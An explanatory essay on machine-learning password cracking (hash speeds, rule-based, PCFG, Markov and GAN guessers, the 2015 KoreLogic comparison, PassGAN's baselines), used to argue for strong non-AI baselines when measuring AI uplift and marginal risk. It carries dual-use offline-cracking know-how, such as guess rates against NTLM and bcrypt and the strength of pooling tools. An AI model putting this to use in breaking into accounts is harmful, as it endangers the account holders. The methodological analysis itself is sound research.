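# What machine learning password cracking teaches about testing AI uplift against strong non-AI baselines

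## Password guessing, baselines and uplift

Password guessing, or password cracking, means trying likely passwords until one works. Thieves do it to get into accounts, administrators to find weak passwords before thieves do, and people locked out of their own encrypted files to get back in. Ordinary software has done this for decades. From 2016, researchers also trained neural networks on leaked passwords to generate guesses, and reported how much the networks improved on the older programs. The size of the improvement depended heavily on how well the researchers had set up the older program and how many guesses they allowed each method.

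People who test AI systems for dangerous uses have the same problem of comparison. To find out whether a chatbot helps someone plan an attack or break into a network, they must first settle what that person could have done without it. A *baseline* is what a person or method achieves without the AI system under test. A *strong baseline* is the best non-AI method or team available for the task, with skilled people to set it up and the same resources as the AI side. Password research shows how a weak baseline affects a result, but following the studies requires some background on how websites store passwords.

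### Hashes and offline guessing

A well-run website stores a *hash* of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same password always gives the same hash, so at login the site hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the password. But someone who steals the database can still hash candidate passwords and look for a match, as *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (2025) explains.

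Attackers used to be able to hash an enormous list of candidate passwords once, keep the table, and look up every stolen hash in it. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes how sites prevented this by adding a random string, the *salt*, to each password before hashing. Salting makes precomputed tables useless, so an attacker has to attack each hash separately, but it doesn't slow down individual guesses.

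All of this is *offline* guessing, in which the thief works on a private copy of the hashes. In *online* guessing, the attacker has to submit each candidate to the real login page, and NIST, the US standards agency, requires services to limit failed attempts. No such limit applies offline, where, according to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, attackers can compute many billions of hashes per second. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, by Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, calls the gap enormous. In the figures SecurityWeek quoted from their work, a password is probably safe online if it can survive a million guesses (10⁶), and offline if it can survive a hundred trillion (10¹⁴). They also found that offline attacks happen in far fewer circumstances than people generally believe.

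An offline attacker is limited only by computing power, and the site's choice of hash function largely determines how many guesses that power allows. Older functions such as MD5 and NTLM are very fast. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (2015), Ur, Segreti and colleagues made about 10 billion guesses a second against NTLM hashes on a machine with six graphics cards. At that rate, 10¹⁴ guesses take a little under three hours. Functions such as bcrypt are deliberately slow because they repeat their work many times. In an experiment in *System Password Security* (2025), guessing was about a million times slower against bcrypt than against MD5, and some very simple passwords that were cracked within seconds under the faster functions lasted nearly ten hours under bcrypt.

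As a rough illustration of the two figures together, the six-card machine would make 10,000 guesses a second if it slowed down by a factor of a million. In the same three hours it would make about 10⁸ guesses, and reaching 10¹⁴ would take more than three centuries. A more recent function, Argon2, lets the site set how much memory and how many iterations each guess requires.

### How the three families produce guesses

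People tend to base their passwords on words, names, dates and a few favourite patterns, so guessing well depends mostly on trying the likely candidates early.

*Rule-based tools* such as Hashcat and John the Ripper start from a word list, usually dictionary words and passwords from old leaks, and alter each entry according to written rules. One rule capitalises the first letter, so that "lucky" becomes "Lucky"; another adds digits at the end. The approach goes back to Morris and Thompson, who in 1979 cracked a third of 3,289 passwords with little more than dictionaries. Rule-based tools don't estimate how likely each guess is, except through the order in which somebody has arranged the words and rules. Their success therefore depends on the list and the rules, and Tran and colleagues point out that good rules take expert knowledge and a lot of time to write. The rules that come with the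 popular tools have been continuously updated for years.

*Probabilistic guessers* use statistics from real text or real passwords. A Markov model estimates the chance of each character from the few characters before it (in English, "h" is much more likely than "q" after a "t") and multiplies those chances to get a probability for the whole password. A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, works with bigger pieces. It counts how often passwords take a certain shape, such as five letters, two digits and a symbol, and how often each pair of digits or each symbol fills its slot. In an example from Tran and colleagues, that shape has probability 0.2, the digits 43 have probability 0.33 and the asterisk has probability 0.4, so the pattern of five letters followed by 43 and an asterisk has probability 0.2 × 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.026. A dictionary then supplies the letters. Both kinds of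 model can list their guesses from most to least probable. When Weir and colleagues applied PCFGs to passwords in 2009, they reported an improvement of 28 to 129 percent over dictionary guessing with John the Ripper, so researchers were comparing new methods with rule-based tools before the neural work began.

*Neural guessers* also learn from leaked passwords, but nobody has to decide in advance how many previous characters to use or how to divide passwords into pieces. The first deep-learning guesser, which Melicher and colleagues published in 2016, builds a password one character at a time. To produce "pass12", the network predicts "p", then uses "p" to predict "a", then "pa" to predict "s", and so on until it predicts the end of the password. The arithmetic is like that of a Markov model, except that the network can use the whole string so far. A generative adversarial network, or GAN,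 instead has one network that turns random numbers into whole passwords and a second that learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the first network until its output is hard to distinguish from real passwords. PassGAN, which its developers compared with the rule-based tools, is a GAN.

### Guess numbers, budgets and curves

The *guess number* of a password is the number of guesses a particular method, with particular training data, makes before reaching it. Because no method can run forever, every comparison also has a *guess budget*, the number of guesses each method may make. Passwords not reached within the budget count as not guessed. A *guess curve* plots the share of test passwords guessed against the number of guesses made. The guesses are usually shown in powers of ten, because easy passwords are guessed early and each further gain takes many times more guesses than the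 last.

Here are some points from two invented curves:

| Guesses made | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 9% | 1% |
| 10⁶ | 22% | 7% |
| 10⁸ | 33% | 20% |
| 10¹⁰ | 38% | 38% |
| 10¹² | 40% | 52% |
| 10¹⁴ | 41% | 61% |

Method A puts its best guesses first and then finds few new passwords, while Method B wastes many early guesses but keeps finding more. A researcher who stopped at 10⁶ guesses could truthfully report that A cracks three times as many passwords as B, and another who continued to 10¹⁴ could truthfully report that B cracks 50% more than A. Which report matters to a real site depends on its hash function. In three hours, the same six-card machine can make about 10⁸ guesses against bcrypt, where A leads by 13 percentage points, and 10¹⁴ against NTLM, where B leads by 20.

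Guessing curves also cross in real data. Ur and colleagues tested passwords of at least eight characters and found that Hashcat cracked fewer than John the Ripper at millions and billions of guesses, but more by 10¹² guesses.

Methods can also differ greatly in what they cost to run for the same number of guesses. In the same study, a Markov model took three days on a server worth roughly $10,000 to generate 10¹⁰ guesses, not including the time to hash them. Hashcat made 10¹⁵ guesses in three days on a graphics card worth about $500. Comparing the two at 10¹⁰ guesses is therefore fair in guess count but strongly favors the Markov model on cost.

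### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute capability

Password research reports the "share of passwords guessed" and the "gain over Hashcat." AI evaluation uses three terms for the corresponding ideas, and people often confuse the three.

*Absolute capability* is what a system can do, without comparison to any alternative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI system changes what a person or group can achieve. Researchers usually measure it by running a trial that compares participants who have the AI system with a control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes a common design in which the control group has basic internet access. *Marginal risk* is the risk an AI system adds beyond the risk from tools and information already available.

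Suppose an AI system correctly answers 90 out of 100 questions about opening safes, taken from an exam for professional locksmiths. That score is its absolute capability, which doesn't depend on who uses it. An apprentice who already scores 92 with a good manual still scores 92 when given the system as well, so the uplift is zero. Someone with no manual goes from 30 to 85 with the system, an uplift of 55 points.

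A system can provide real uplift and still have a small marginal risk, meaning it leads to few additional burglaries. If every public library lends the manual, the second person could have borrowed it, and the system adds little risk. If the manual is hard to get, the added risk still depends on how many would-be burglars lacked only the knowledge, and how many the alarm would have stopped anyway.

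*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. The paper measures it as performance with the AI divided by performance without it, which comes to 1 for the apprentice and about 2.8 for the person with no manual. It criticizes current red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, because testing tends to stop as soon as harmful text appears. Reports of such exercises rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with a search engine, so they establish an absolute capability but not the uplift.

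*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes improvement, when access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is fair, and it is safest to read uplift as a change that can be zero or negative. The paper also notes that RAND, the research organisation, has used the word for any increase in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute for help to people who mean harm, and OpenAI for changes from one model version to the next.

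The idea of marginal risk came out of an argument over open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose weights (the learned numbers that make them work) anyone can download. Some researchers had warned that these models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, and others answered that the information was already on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records that a policy brief had urged people to consider marginal risk relative to closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then turned this advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), borrowing from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst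 then presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Their example of a model that simply duplicates an existing risk is one that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. The procedure did not always favour open models. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but considerable for faked intimate images of real people, where fine-tuned models had made the job much easier for non-experts than Photoshop had.

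The idea soon entered company policy, but in a less precise form. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines a developer might use, including human performance, the state of the world in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about specifying which baseline they meant, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they have no shared one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. A claim of low marginal risk is hard to interpret without a stated baseline, just as a percentage of passwords guessed is hard to interpret without the number of guesses allowed.

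### Why passwords make a useful test bed

A password guess is correct if its hash equals the stored hash, so experts don't have to judge whether an answer was good enough. Researchers can also test the real task, using passwords that have already leaked or that volunteers made up for a study. Researchers studying biological weapons cannot do the equivalent, so they have to find a harmless substitute and argue that it resembles the dangerous task.

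Password-guessing trials are also cheap and quick. A $500 graphics card can make 10¹⁵ guesses in three days, so a sceptic who thinks the older tool had a poor word list can change the list and rerun the comparison on the same passwords. By contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a large uplift study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model.

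Finally, the non-AI tools came first and had time to mature. Dictionary guessing was in print in 1979, Markov models for passwords in 2005 and PCFGs in 2009. By the time the first deep-learning guesser appeared in 2016, practitioners had spent decades collecting word lists and refining rules, so anyone who wanted to show that a neural network added something had a strong baseline to test it against.

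## The 2015 test of cracking tools against professionals

The strong baseline existed, but researchers seldom used it. They usually represented the older tools with John the Ripper and its default rules. In *Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues measured their gain of 28 to 129 percent against those rules, which they called "as close to an industry standard as we could find". They gave both programs the same dictionaries and stopped their own at the number of guesses the default rules could produce, which was about 38 million in one run. The comparison was fair at that budget, but the budget was tiny for an offline attack. The six-card machine described earlier would make 38 million NTLM guesses in about four milliseconds.

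*A Study of Probabilistic Password Models* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2014) found that good Markov models clearly beat PCFGs after the first million or so guesses. That gave the field a ranking, with Markov models first, PCFGs second and the rule-based tools last. The one earlier warning against trusting any such ranking came from *Password Strength* (Dell'Amico, Michiardi and Roudier, 2010), which found that the best technique depended on how many guesses the attacker could make and suggested using several techniques one after another.

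Researchers had begun to measure password strength by running a single cracking program and recording how many guesses it needed for each password. A badly configured program makes every password look stronger than it is, and nobody had checked whether these programs guessed nearly as well as a real attacker. Ur and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland, therefore configured Hashcat, John the Ripper, a PCFG and a Markov model as well as they could, and paid a password-recovery firm, KoreLogic, to attack the same passwords.

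### Passwords the professionals had not seen

The 13,345 test passwords came from people who had made them up for the group's earlier studies, under several different policies:

| Set | Passwords | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3,062 | At least 8 characters |
| Complex | 3,000 | At least 8 characters, with lowercase, uppercase, digits and symbols; the letters alone must not form an entry in a cracking word list |
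| LongBasic | 2,054 | At least 16 characters |
| LongComplex | 990 | At least 12 characters, of at least three types |
| Complex pilot | 4,239 | Comparable to Complex; only for side trials with the professionals |

The group didn't use a famous leak, which would have been easier to get and much larger, because KoreLogic's analysts would already have known most or all of the passwords in it. A high score might only have shown that they remembered the leak. Also, no major leak contained passwords made under strict policies, which were the ones the group most wanted to study.

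All four automated approaches learned from the same mixture of leaked passwords and dictionaries, which had 19.4 million distinct entries. The rule-based tools can take it only as an ordered list of words, while the two statistical models also use how often each password occurs.

KoreLogic was a credible choice of expert because it had run a well-known password-cracking contest at the DEF CON hacker conference since 2010 and had done recovery work for many Fortune 500 companies. Its analysts used their own word lists and rules, refined over ten years of audits, and made more than 10¹⁴ guesses against each set they attacked. They skipped the Basic set because the automated tools could already crack most of it. Few companies had long-password policies, so the analysts were less familiar with them. The researchers therefore gave the analysts half of each long set in plain text to study and tested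 them on the other half.

### Default and expert configurations

Hashcat has no official default rules, but people often use a small set called Best64 as the default. The PassGAN paper used it in its own comparison two years later. Hashcat cracked about 2 percent of the Complex passwords with Best64 and 30 percent with an expert's rules, using the same word list. John the Ripper went from under 3 percent with its stock rules to 29 percent with a larger public set.

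The default rules did badly because they ran out of guesses. Best64 was the most efficient per guess of the four rule sets that Ur and colleagues tried with Hashcat, but it ran out after about 10⁹ guesses. John the Ripper's 23 stock rules produced fewer than 100,000 guesses that satisfied the Complex policy. The expert rules were less efficient at first but kept finding passwords into the trillions of guesses. Most of the expert rules came from Matt Marx, a password researcher at the security firm MWR InfoSecurity, who shared the 1.4 million rules he used in his own audits. Researchers in 2015 could therefore get a strong baseline by asking a practitioner.

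The effect was about as large on the LongComplex set and smaller on Basic and LongBasic, so the fifteenfold gap for Hashcat on Complex passwords is close to a worst case. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to make stored passwords harder to crack, found that going from 64 rules to 1.27 million changed the share of ordinary, unprotected passwords recovered by only 18 percentage points. The number of rules therefore explains only part of a tool's performance, though an 18-point difference can still make two equally good methods look far apart.

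Configuration mattered for the academic models too. The newer version of PCFG that Ur and colleagues used consistently beat their reconstruction of the 2009 original. On 350 passwords made only of digits, the original found about half in its first 10 million guesses and no more even after 10¹⁴ guesses. Using the 2009 version as the PCFG baseline would have made a new method look better than it should, just as using stock rules would.

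Later researchers tried to make good configuration less dependent on access to an expert. *Reasoning Analytically About Password-Cracking Software* (2019) introduced ways to find better rule orderings and missing words from leaked data. It also noted that real attackers seldom use probabilistic models. In *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning* (2020), Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues trained a neural network to choose suitable rules for each word, as an expert might. They found that standard off-the-shelf attacks could sometimes get the same results with a tenth of the guesses. The neural network made the rule-based attack stronger, which would also make it a harder baseline for other neural methods to beat.

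*PassGPT+* (2026), which compares new language-model guessers with earlier methods, still takes its rule-based baseline from Hashcat's built-in rule modes. It presents this baseline as the "current state of the art in rule-based password cracking". Given the 2015 results, that description needs evidence that someone experienced chose the rules.

### Rankings that changed with the budget

After Ur and colleagues tuned all the tools, the old ranking no longer held. On Basic passwords, the Markov model was slightly ahead at first, but PCFG later overtook it. By 10¹² guesses, PCFG, John the Ripper and Hashcat had each cracked between 60 and 70 percent. Earlier papers had reported large gaps between methods on similar passwords.

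The harder sets produced large gaps, but the leader changed. By a billion guesses, PCFG had cracked 20 percent of the Complex passwords, while each rule-based tool had cracked under 3 percent. The rule-based tools improved quickly after about 10¹⁰ guesses. John the Ripper reached roughly 30 percent at almost 10¹² guesses, and Hashcat reached that level at over 10¹³. On the LongBasic set, Hashcat was slightly behind John the Ripper at a billion guesses but finished well ahead. It cracked over 20 percent of the passwords, compared with 16 percent for PCFG and 10 percent for John the Ripper, which had run out of guesses.

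So the results did not produce a new ranking to replace the old one. PCFG was more than six times as good as Hashcat at a billion guesses on Complex passwords, but Hashcat was first at the end of the LongBasic runs.

Both of those comparisons count guesses and leave out their cost. The three-day runs of Hashcat and the Markov model, mentioned earlier, look like this with PCFG added and the guesses divided by the price of the machine:

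| Approach | Hardware | Guesses in three days | Guesses per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashcat | One graphics card, about $500 | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |
| PCFG | Server, about $10,000 | 10¹³ | 10⁹ |
| Markov model | The same server | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |

For the same money, Hashcat made about two million times as many guesses as the Markov model. Part of that gap arose because the Markov program was research code that nobody had optimised for speed, but part of it would remain in any version. A rule-based tool does the same small amount of work for every guess. The Markov model must keep a growing tree of partial passwords and their probabilities in memory, so each guess takes more work than the last.

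Whether this matters depends on the website's hash function. If the site uses bcrypt and the attacker can test 10,000 guesses a second, as in the earlier illustration, a billion guesses take about 28 hours, nearly all of it spent hashing. The attacker should therefore prefer the guesses most likely to succeed. For Complex passwords those come from PCFG, which cracks 20 percent, compared with Hashcat's 3 percent.

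Against NTLM, the six-card machine makes 10¹³ guesses in about 17 minutes, by which point Hashcat had cracked nearly 30 percent of the passwords. In the same time, the $10,000 server would have produced only about 4 × 10¹⁰ PCFG guesses. All four automated approaches combined had not reached 30 percent after that many guesses, so PCFG alone had not either. PCFG's sixfold lead at equal guesses therefore disappears at equal time, even though its server cost several times as much. This is rough arithmetic from the published speeds, and Ur and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves. They did conclude that, in general, probabilistic methods suit slow hashes and Hashcat suits fast ones.

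This helps to explain why practitioners and academics preferred different tools, since each group's tools had a real advantage when measured in that group's own unit. Five years later, Pasquini and colleagues found that people outside research still hardly considered the more advanced probabilistic and neural models, because the models were too slow.

### When the professionals pulled ahead

As expected, the professionals at KoreLogic did better than any single automated approach. Within 10¹⁴ guesses, they cracked 44 percent of the Complex passwords and 33 percent of each long set. The best automated approach cracked about 30 percent of Complex and a little over 20 percent of LongBasic.

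The professionals were surprisingly slow to overtake the automated approaches. On LongComplex passwords, all four automated approaches led from the first guess until past 10¹³, even though the professionals had studied half the set beforehand. On LongBasic, the automated approaches led for the first million guesses. On Complex passwords, the Markov model led again from around a million guesses until its run ended at 50 million. An evaluator who had hired KoreLogic and stopped the test at a billion guesses could have reported that free software beats professional crackers at long passwords with mixed characters.

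The professionals' success rate rose sharply on all three sets after 10¹³ guesses, when an experienced analyst studied the passwords cracked so far, identified common habits of the people who made them, and wrote new rules to match. Hashcat was the only automated approach to pass 10¹³ guesses on every set, and it kept finding passwords but had no comparable jump. The four automated approaches could not learn from their successes during a run.

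Ur and colleagues used the pilot set to find out which parts of the professionals' method mattered. They had KoreLogic attack it four times under different restrictions:

| Trial | Word list | Rules | New rules during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers' own | KoreLogic's choice | No |
| 2 | KoreLogic's choice | Public rules from the firm's 2010 contest | No |
| 3 | KoreLogic's choice | KoreLogic's choice | No |
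| 4 | KoreLogic's choice | KoreLogic's choice | Yes, after 10¹⁴ guesses |

Taking away the firm's private rules weakened the attack far more than taking away its private word list. Letting the analysts write new rules immediately made a major difference. The professionals' advantage therefore came partly from a file of rules, which a firm could in principle give to anyone, as Marx did with his, and partly from the analysts' judgement about this particular set of passwords, which they formed only once the attack was under way.

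The second source is harder to build into a baseline, because a researcher can copy an expert's settings and still leave out much of what the expert would do during the test.

### Pooling the automated tools

Few researchers can hire KoreLogic, so the study's most useful result was a cheaper substitute. For each password, Ur and colleagues took the smallest guess number that any of the four automated approaches needed, which they called *Min_auto*. If John the Ripper guessed a password on guess 5,000, PCFG guessed it on guess 2 million and the other two never did, the password's *Min_auto* was 5,000.

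A pool can never do worse than its best member, but how much better it would do was an open question. The pool cracked 30 percent of the Complex passwords in just under 10¹¹ guesses, while John the Ripper alone needed almost 10¹² and Hashcat over 10¹³. By 10¹³ guesses the pool had cracked more than 40 percent, close to KoreLogic's final 44 percent. Up to about 10¹³ guesses, the professionals never did substantially better than the pool on any password set, and they often did worse.

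The pool's guess numbers are low partly because of hindsight, since an attacker doesn't know in advance which tool will find which password. An attacker who took one guess from each of the four tools in turn would still reach every password within four times its pooled guess number, which is a small difference on a scale of powers of ten. The pool's advantage in time and money could be much larger, because one of the four tools, the Markov model, is very slow.

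Pooling worked because the tools found different passwords. Ur and colleagues left out the Markov model, whose runs were too short to compare, and counted how many of the other three tools cracked each password. Of the Basic passwords that at least one of these tools cracked, three-quarters were cracked by all three. On the three harder sets, 28 percent of the cracked passwords were cracked by only one tool.

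John the Ripper and PCFG sometimes differed greatly on individual passwords. John the Ripper tried "P@ssw0rd!" as its 801st Complex guess, while PCFG never tried it because it splits the password into six unrelated fragments and does not recognize the disguised word. PCFG reached "Abc@1993" within 50,000 guesses, and John the Ripper never did. For 51 percent of the passwords that at least one of these two tools cracked, their guess numbers differed by more than a factor of ten.

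These differences mean that a study's conclusions can depend on which tool it used. Among Basic passwords, the Markov model cracked 63 percent of those with one type of character and 52 percent of those with two, which suggests that a second type makes passwords stronger. PCFG cracked 78 and 86 percent, which suggests the opposite. The choice of tool mattered much less for broader questions. Any one of the four tools, if configured well, led to fairly similar conclusions about which password policy gave the strongest passwords overall.

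Later work supports pooling. *Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (Parish, Cushing and colleagues, 2020) compared six guessers and found that they often produced different guesses even when trained on the same data. Combinations of guessers that need little computation cracked as many passwords as computationally intensive guessers and ran faster. The Carnegie Mellon group added its 2016 neural guesser to the pool. Melicher, Ur and colleagues reported in *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)* (2017) that the pool still beat the neural guesser alone. By then more than 30 universities were using the group's free service, which takes a list of passwords and returns their guess numbers. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) plots the pooled minimum as a reference line beside its own models and six others.

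The pool approximates a good professional, but a better attacker is possible. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) estimated how well an attacker would do if they knew exactly how common every password was. For passwords leaked from the web host 000webhost, it found with 99 percent confidence that this attacker would have at least a 39 percent chance of cracking a randomly chosen password within about 8.3 million guesses. The estimate based on leading cracking models was 14 percent.

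### How far the result carries

One weakness of the test is that volunteers made the passwords for a study, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, and had no real account to protect. Ur and colleagues therefore repeated the Basic analysis on 15,000 passwords from the RockYou leak and 15,000 from a Yahoo leak, and got approximately the same results. This is good evidence that the automated tools' results hold for real passwords. It isn't direct evidence about the professionals, who never attacked the Basic set, so the comparison with KoreLogic rests entirely on study passwords. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (2013), by Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, provides some indirect support. It is one of two studies the group cites for the view that such passwords resemble those on valuable real accounts in many ways.

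KoreLogic was also the only firm tested, and it was not fully independent of the automated tools. The larger rule set that improved John the Ripper's poor results, and that supplemented Marx's rules in Hashcat, came from KoreLogic's 2010 contest. So two of the four tools in the pool contained some of the firm's past work. The result is still useful to someone who wants a strong baseline, since the rules are public. But another firm with different methods might have cracked more of the passwords that the pool missed.

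The runs also had different lengths. On Complex passwords, the Markov model stopped before 100 million guesses and PCFG at 10¹², while KoreLogic went past 10¹⁴. Ur and colleagues therefore compared approaches only at equal guess numbers. Even then, Hashcat is at somewhat of a disadvantage, because for fast hashes it can't skip guesses that break the password policy, and those guesses count toward its total.

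The more serious difficulty is that most of the evidence for the pool as a substitute for professionals comes from before the professionals had adapted to anything they had cracked. The group vouches for the pool at least up to about 10¹³ guesses, roughly where the automated runs ended, and the analyst wrote the new rules at 10¹³. I would trust the pool less as a stand-in for an expert with weeks to spend on one target. Ur and colleagues named automatic adaptation as an area for future work.

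The prices and speeds are from 2015. Newer graphics cards and better-written Markov programs would change every figure in the hardware table, and could change the point at which one method becomes a better buy than another.

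## PassGAN's claims against rule-based tools

In September 2017, two years after the test with KoreLogic, Hitaj, Gasti and two colleagues proposed cracking passwords without hand-written rules. In *PassGAN*, they trained a generative adversarial network on leaked passwords and compared its guesses with those of Hashcat, John the Ripper and several statistical and neural models. They called the approach "revolutionary" because it needed no knowledge of passwords and no human intervention. In their best-known result, PassGAN's and Hashcat's guesses together matched 51 to 73 percent more passwords than Hashcat's alone.

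For its Hashcat baseline, the PassGAN paper used Best64, the small rule set that had done much worse than an expert's rules in 2015. It also let PassGAN make many more guesses than Best64. The paper's tables are detailed enough to compare the two at equal numbers of guesses, and Best64 then matches about twice as many RockYou passwords as PassGAN.

### How the network learns

PassGAN has two networks. The *generator* turns 128 random numbers into a string of up to ten characters, and the *discriminator* scores how real each string looks. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's scoring and adjusting the generator so that its strings score higher. The generator never receives a real password and learns about passwords only from how the discriminator scores its output.

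In the original mathematics of GANs, the discriminator gives each string x a probability f(x) of being real. For one real password x and one generated string g(z), where z stands for the random numbers, training pushes this quantity in two directions:

log f(x) + log(1 − f(g(z)))

The discriminator's updates raise the GAN objective, and the generator's updates lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives the real password a 0.9 probability of being real and the fake 0.2. The objective is then log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives both passwords 0.5, the objective falls to about −1.39. PassGAN uses the improved Wasserstein GAN, a later variant that uses a distance between the real and generated distributions and trains more stably. Hitaj and colleagues trained it for 199,000 rounds on batches of 64 passwords, with ten discriminator updates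 for each generator update.

PassGAN's trained generator draws passwords at random rather than in ranked order. It draws common ones more often, so many are repeats, and 50 billion draws gave only about 7 billion different passwords. Hitaj and colleagues found that its frequencies matched the real ones well for the most common passwords but were less accurate for rarer ones. PassGAN's good guesses are scattered among bad ones, whereas a PCFG can put its most probable guesses first. This is a serious handicap for PassGAN when guesses are limited. The paper's comparisons count only unique guesses, so the repeats don't count against it there.

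### Passwords the network had not seen

The training data came from RockYou, a 2009 leak of 32.5 million passwords in plain text. Hitaj and colleagues kept the passwords of ten characters or fewer, trained every method on 80 percent of them and set aside the rest for testing. They then removed every test password that also appeared in the training set, which left 1,978,367 unique passwords. A second test used 40.6 million unique LinkedIn passwords, also excluding any in the training set.

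The deletion makes sense for testing whether a network can produce passwords that weren't in its training data, but it also removes the easiest part of a real attack. Before the deletion, the test portion had 3,094,199 different passwords, and 36 percent of them were in the training list. An attacker could have guessed all of those by trying every password in the list, which would have taken under 10 million guesses. PassGAN matched 1,350,178 passwords in the full test portion and 676,439 in the reduced one, so it reproduced only about 60 percent of the test passwords that were in the list.

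Parish and colleagues later included this method of reading out the training passwords in their comparison as the "Identity guesser". Trained on a merged set of leaks, it matched 47.6 percent of LinkedIn passwords with 67 million guesses, while Melicher and colleagues' neural guesser matched 63.1 percent with 2 billion. Much of a neural guesser's raw score can therefore come from passwords that can be guessed without a neural network. Hitaj and colleagues avoided crediting PassGAN for such passwords by counting only matches that were not in its training data.

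### What changed between versions

The 2017 version reported a gain over Hashcat alone of 18 to 24 percent. A revised preprint raised this to 51 to 73 percent and compared PassGAN with Melicher and colleagues' neural guesser, which Hitaj and colleagues call FLA. The 2019 conference version kept the higher figures, added a PCFG to the comparison, and gave more exact counts of the guesses PassGAN needed to overtake some of the other tools. The figures for Best64 are the same in the revised preprint and the conference version.

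### The comparison at equal budgets

On the unseen RockYou passwords, Best64 made about 362 million unique guesses and matched 630,068 passwords, or 31.8 percent. PassGAN had matched 298,608, or 15.1 percent, after 356 million unique guesses, the nearest total recorded for it. It needed about 5.06 billion unique guesses, some 14 times as many as Best64, to match the same number of passwords.

The same calculation works for every tool in the 2019 version:

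| Method | Unique guesses | RockYou passwords matched | PassGAN guesses needed to draw level | Ratio, RockYou | Ratio, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashcat, Best64 | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 31.8% | 5.06 × 10⁹ | 14 | 10 |
| FLA (neural) | 7.4 × 10⁸ | 33.0% | 6 × 10⁹ | 8 | 8 |
| Markov model | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 26.9% | 2.47 × 10⁹ | 5 | 3.2 |
| Hashcat, gen2 | 10⁹ | 30.2% | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| PCFG | 10⁹ | 24.6% | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2.1 | 3.6 |
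| John the Ripper, SpiderLab | 10⁹ | 23.3% | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 | 2.7 |

A few of the ratios are slightly too high, because the source gives the next recorded PassGAN total after it caught up with a rival, not the exact point where it did. But every ratio is above 1, and with the same number of guesses as each rival, PassGAN matched fewer passwords in both sets.

Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that PassGAN needed more guesses. They describe the number as within one order of magnitude of each other tool's, though a ratio of 14 is slightly more than that. Their claim that PassGAN surpassed the other tools depends on letting it keep guessing. At about 7 billion unique guesses, it had matched 34.2 percent of the RockYou passwords, more than any other tool, but no other tool had made more than a billion guesses.

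Hitaj and colleagues had a good reason to let PassGAN keep guessing, because a generator can continue after a rule set applied to a fixed word list has run out of guesses. In these experiments, though, Best64 was the only rule set that had run out. For gen2 and SpiderLab, they took a random sample of a billion guesses from a larger output. They stopped the PCFG at a billion guesses and FLA at a probability threshold, although they reported that FLA's published advantage over older methods appeared at 10¹⁰ guesses and beyond. Best64 is also a poor example of how soon rules run out, since the expert rules that Ur and colleagues borrowed in 2015 were still finding passwords after trillions of guesses.

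Random sampling probably hurt the SpiderLab set in particular. This set is a version of the rules from KoreLogic's 2010 contest. Those rules had greatly improved John the Ripper's results in the 2015 test, but mostly after 10¹⁰ guesses. A random sample of a billion guesses is too small to show how well such a set performs over a long attack, and it also loses the benefit of trying the most common words first.

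### Where 51 and 73 percent come from

To test the tools in combination, Hitaj and colleagues removed the passwords that Best64 had matched and tried PassGAN's 7 billion guesses on the rest. The counts support several different percentages:

| | RockYou | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords matched by Best64 | 630,068 | 7,174,990 |
| Further passwords matched by PassGAN | 320,365 | 5,262,427 |
| Further matches as a share of Best64's matches | 51% | 73% |
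| Further matches as a share of what Best64 missed | 24% | 16% |
| Further matches as a share of the whole test set | 16% | 13% |

All of these percentages are correct, but the abstract uses the third row, which divides PassGAN's additional matches by Best64's matches. That figure rises when Best64 matches fewer passwords, which is why it is higher for LinkedIn even though PassGAN found a smaller share of the remaining passwords there. If Best64 had matched half as many LinkedIn passwords and PassGAN had still added 5.26 million, the gain in the abstract would have been 147 percent.

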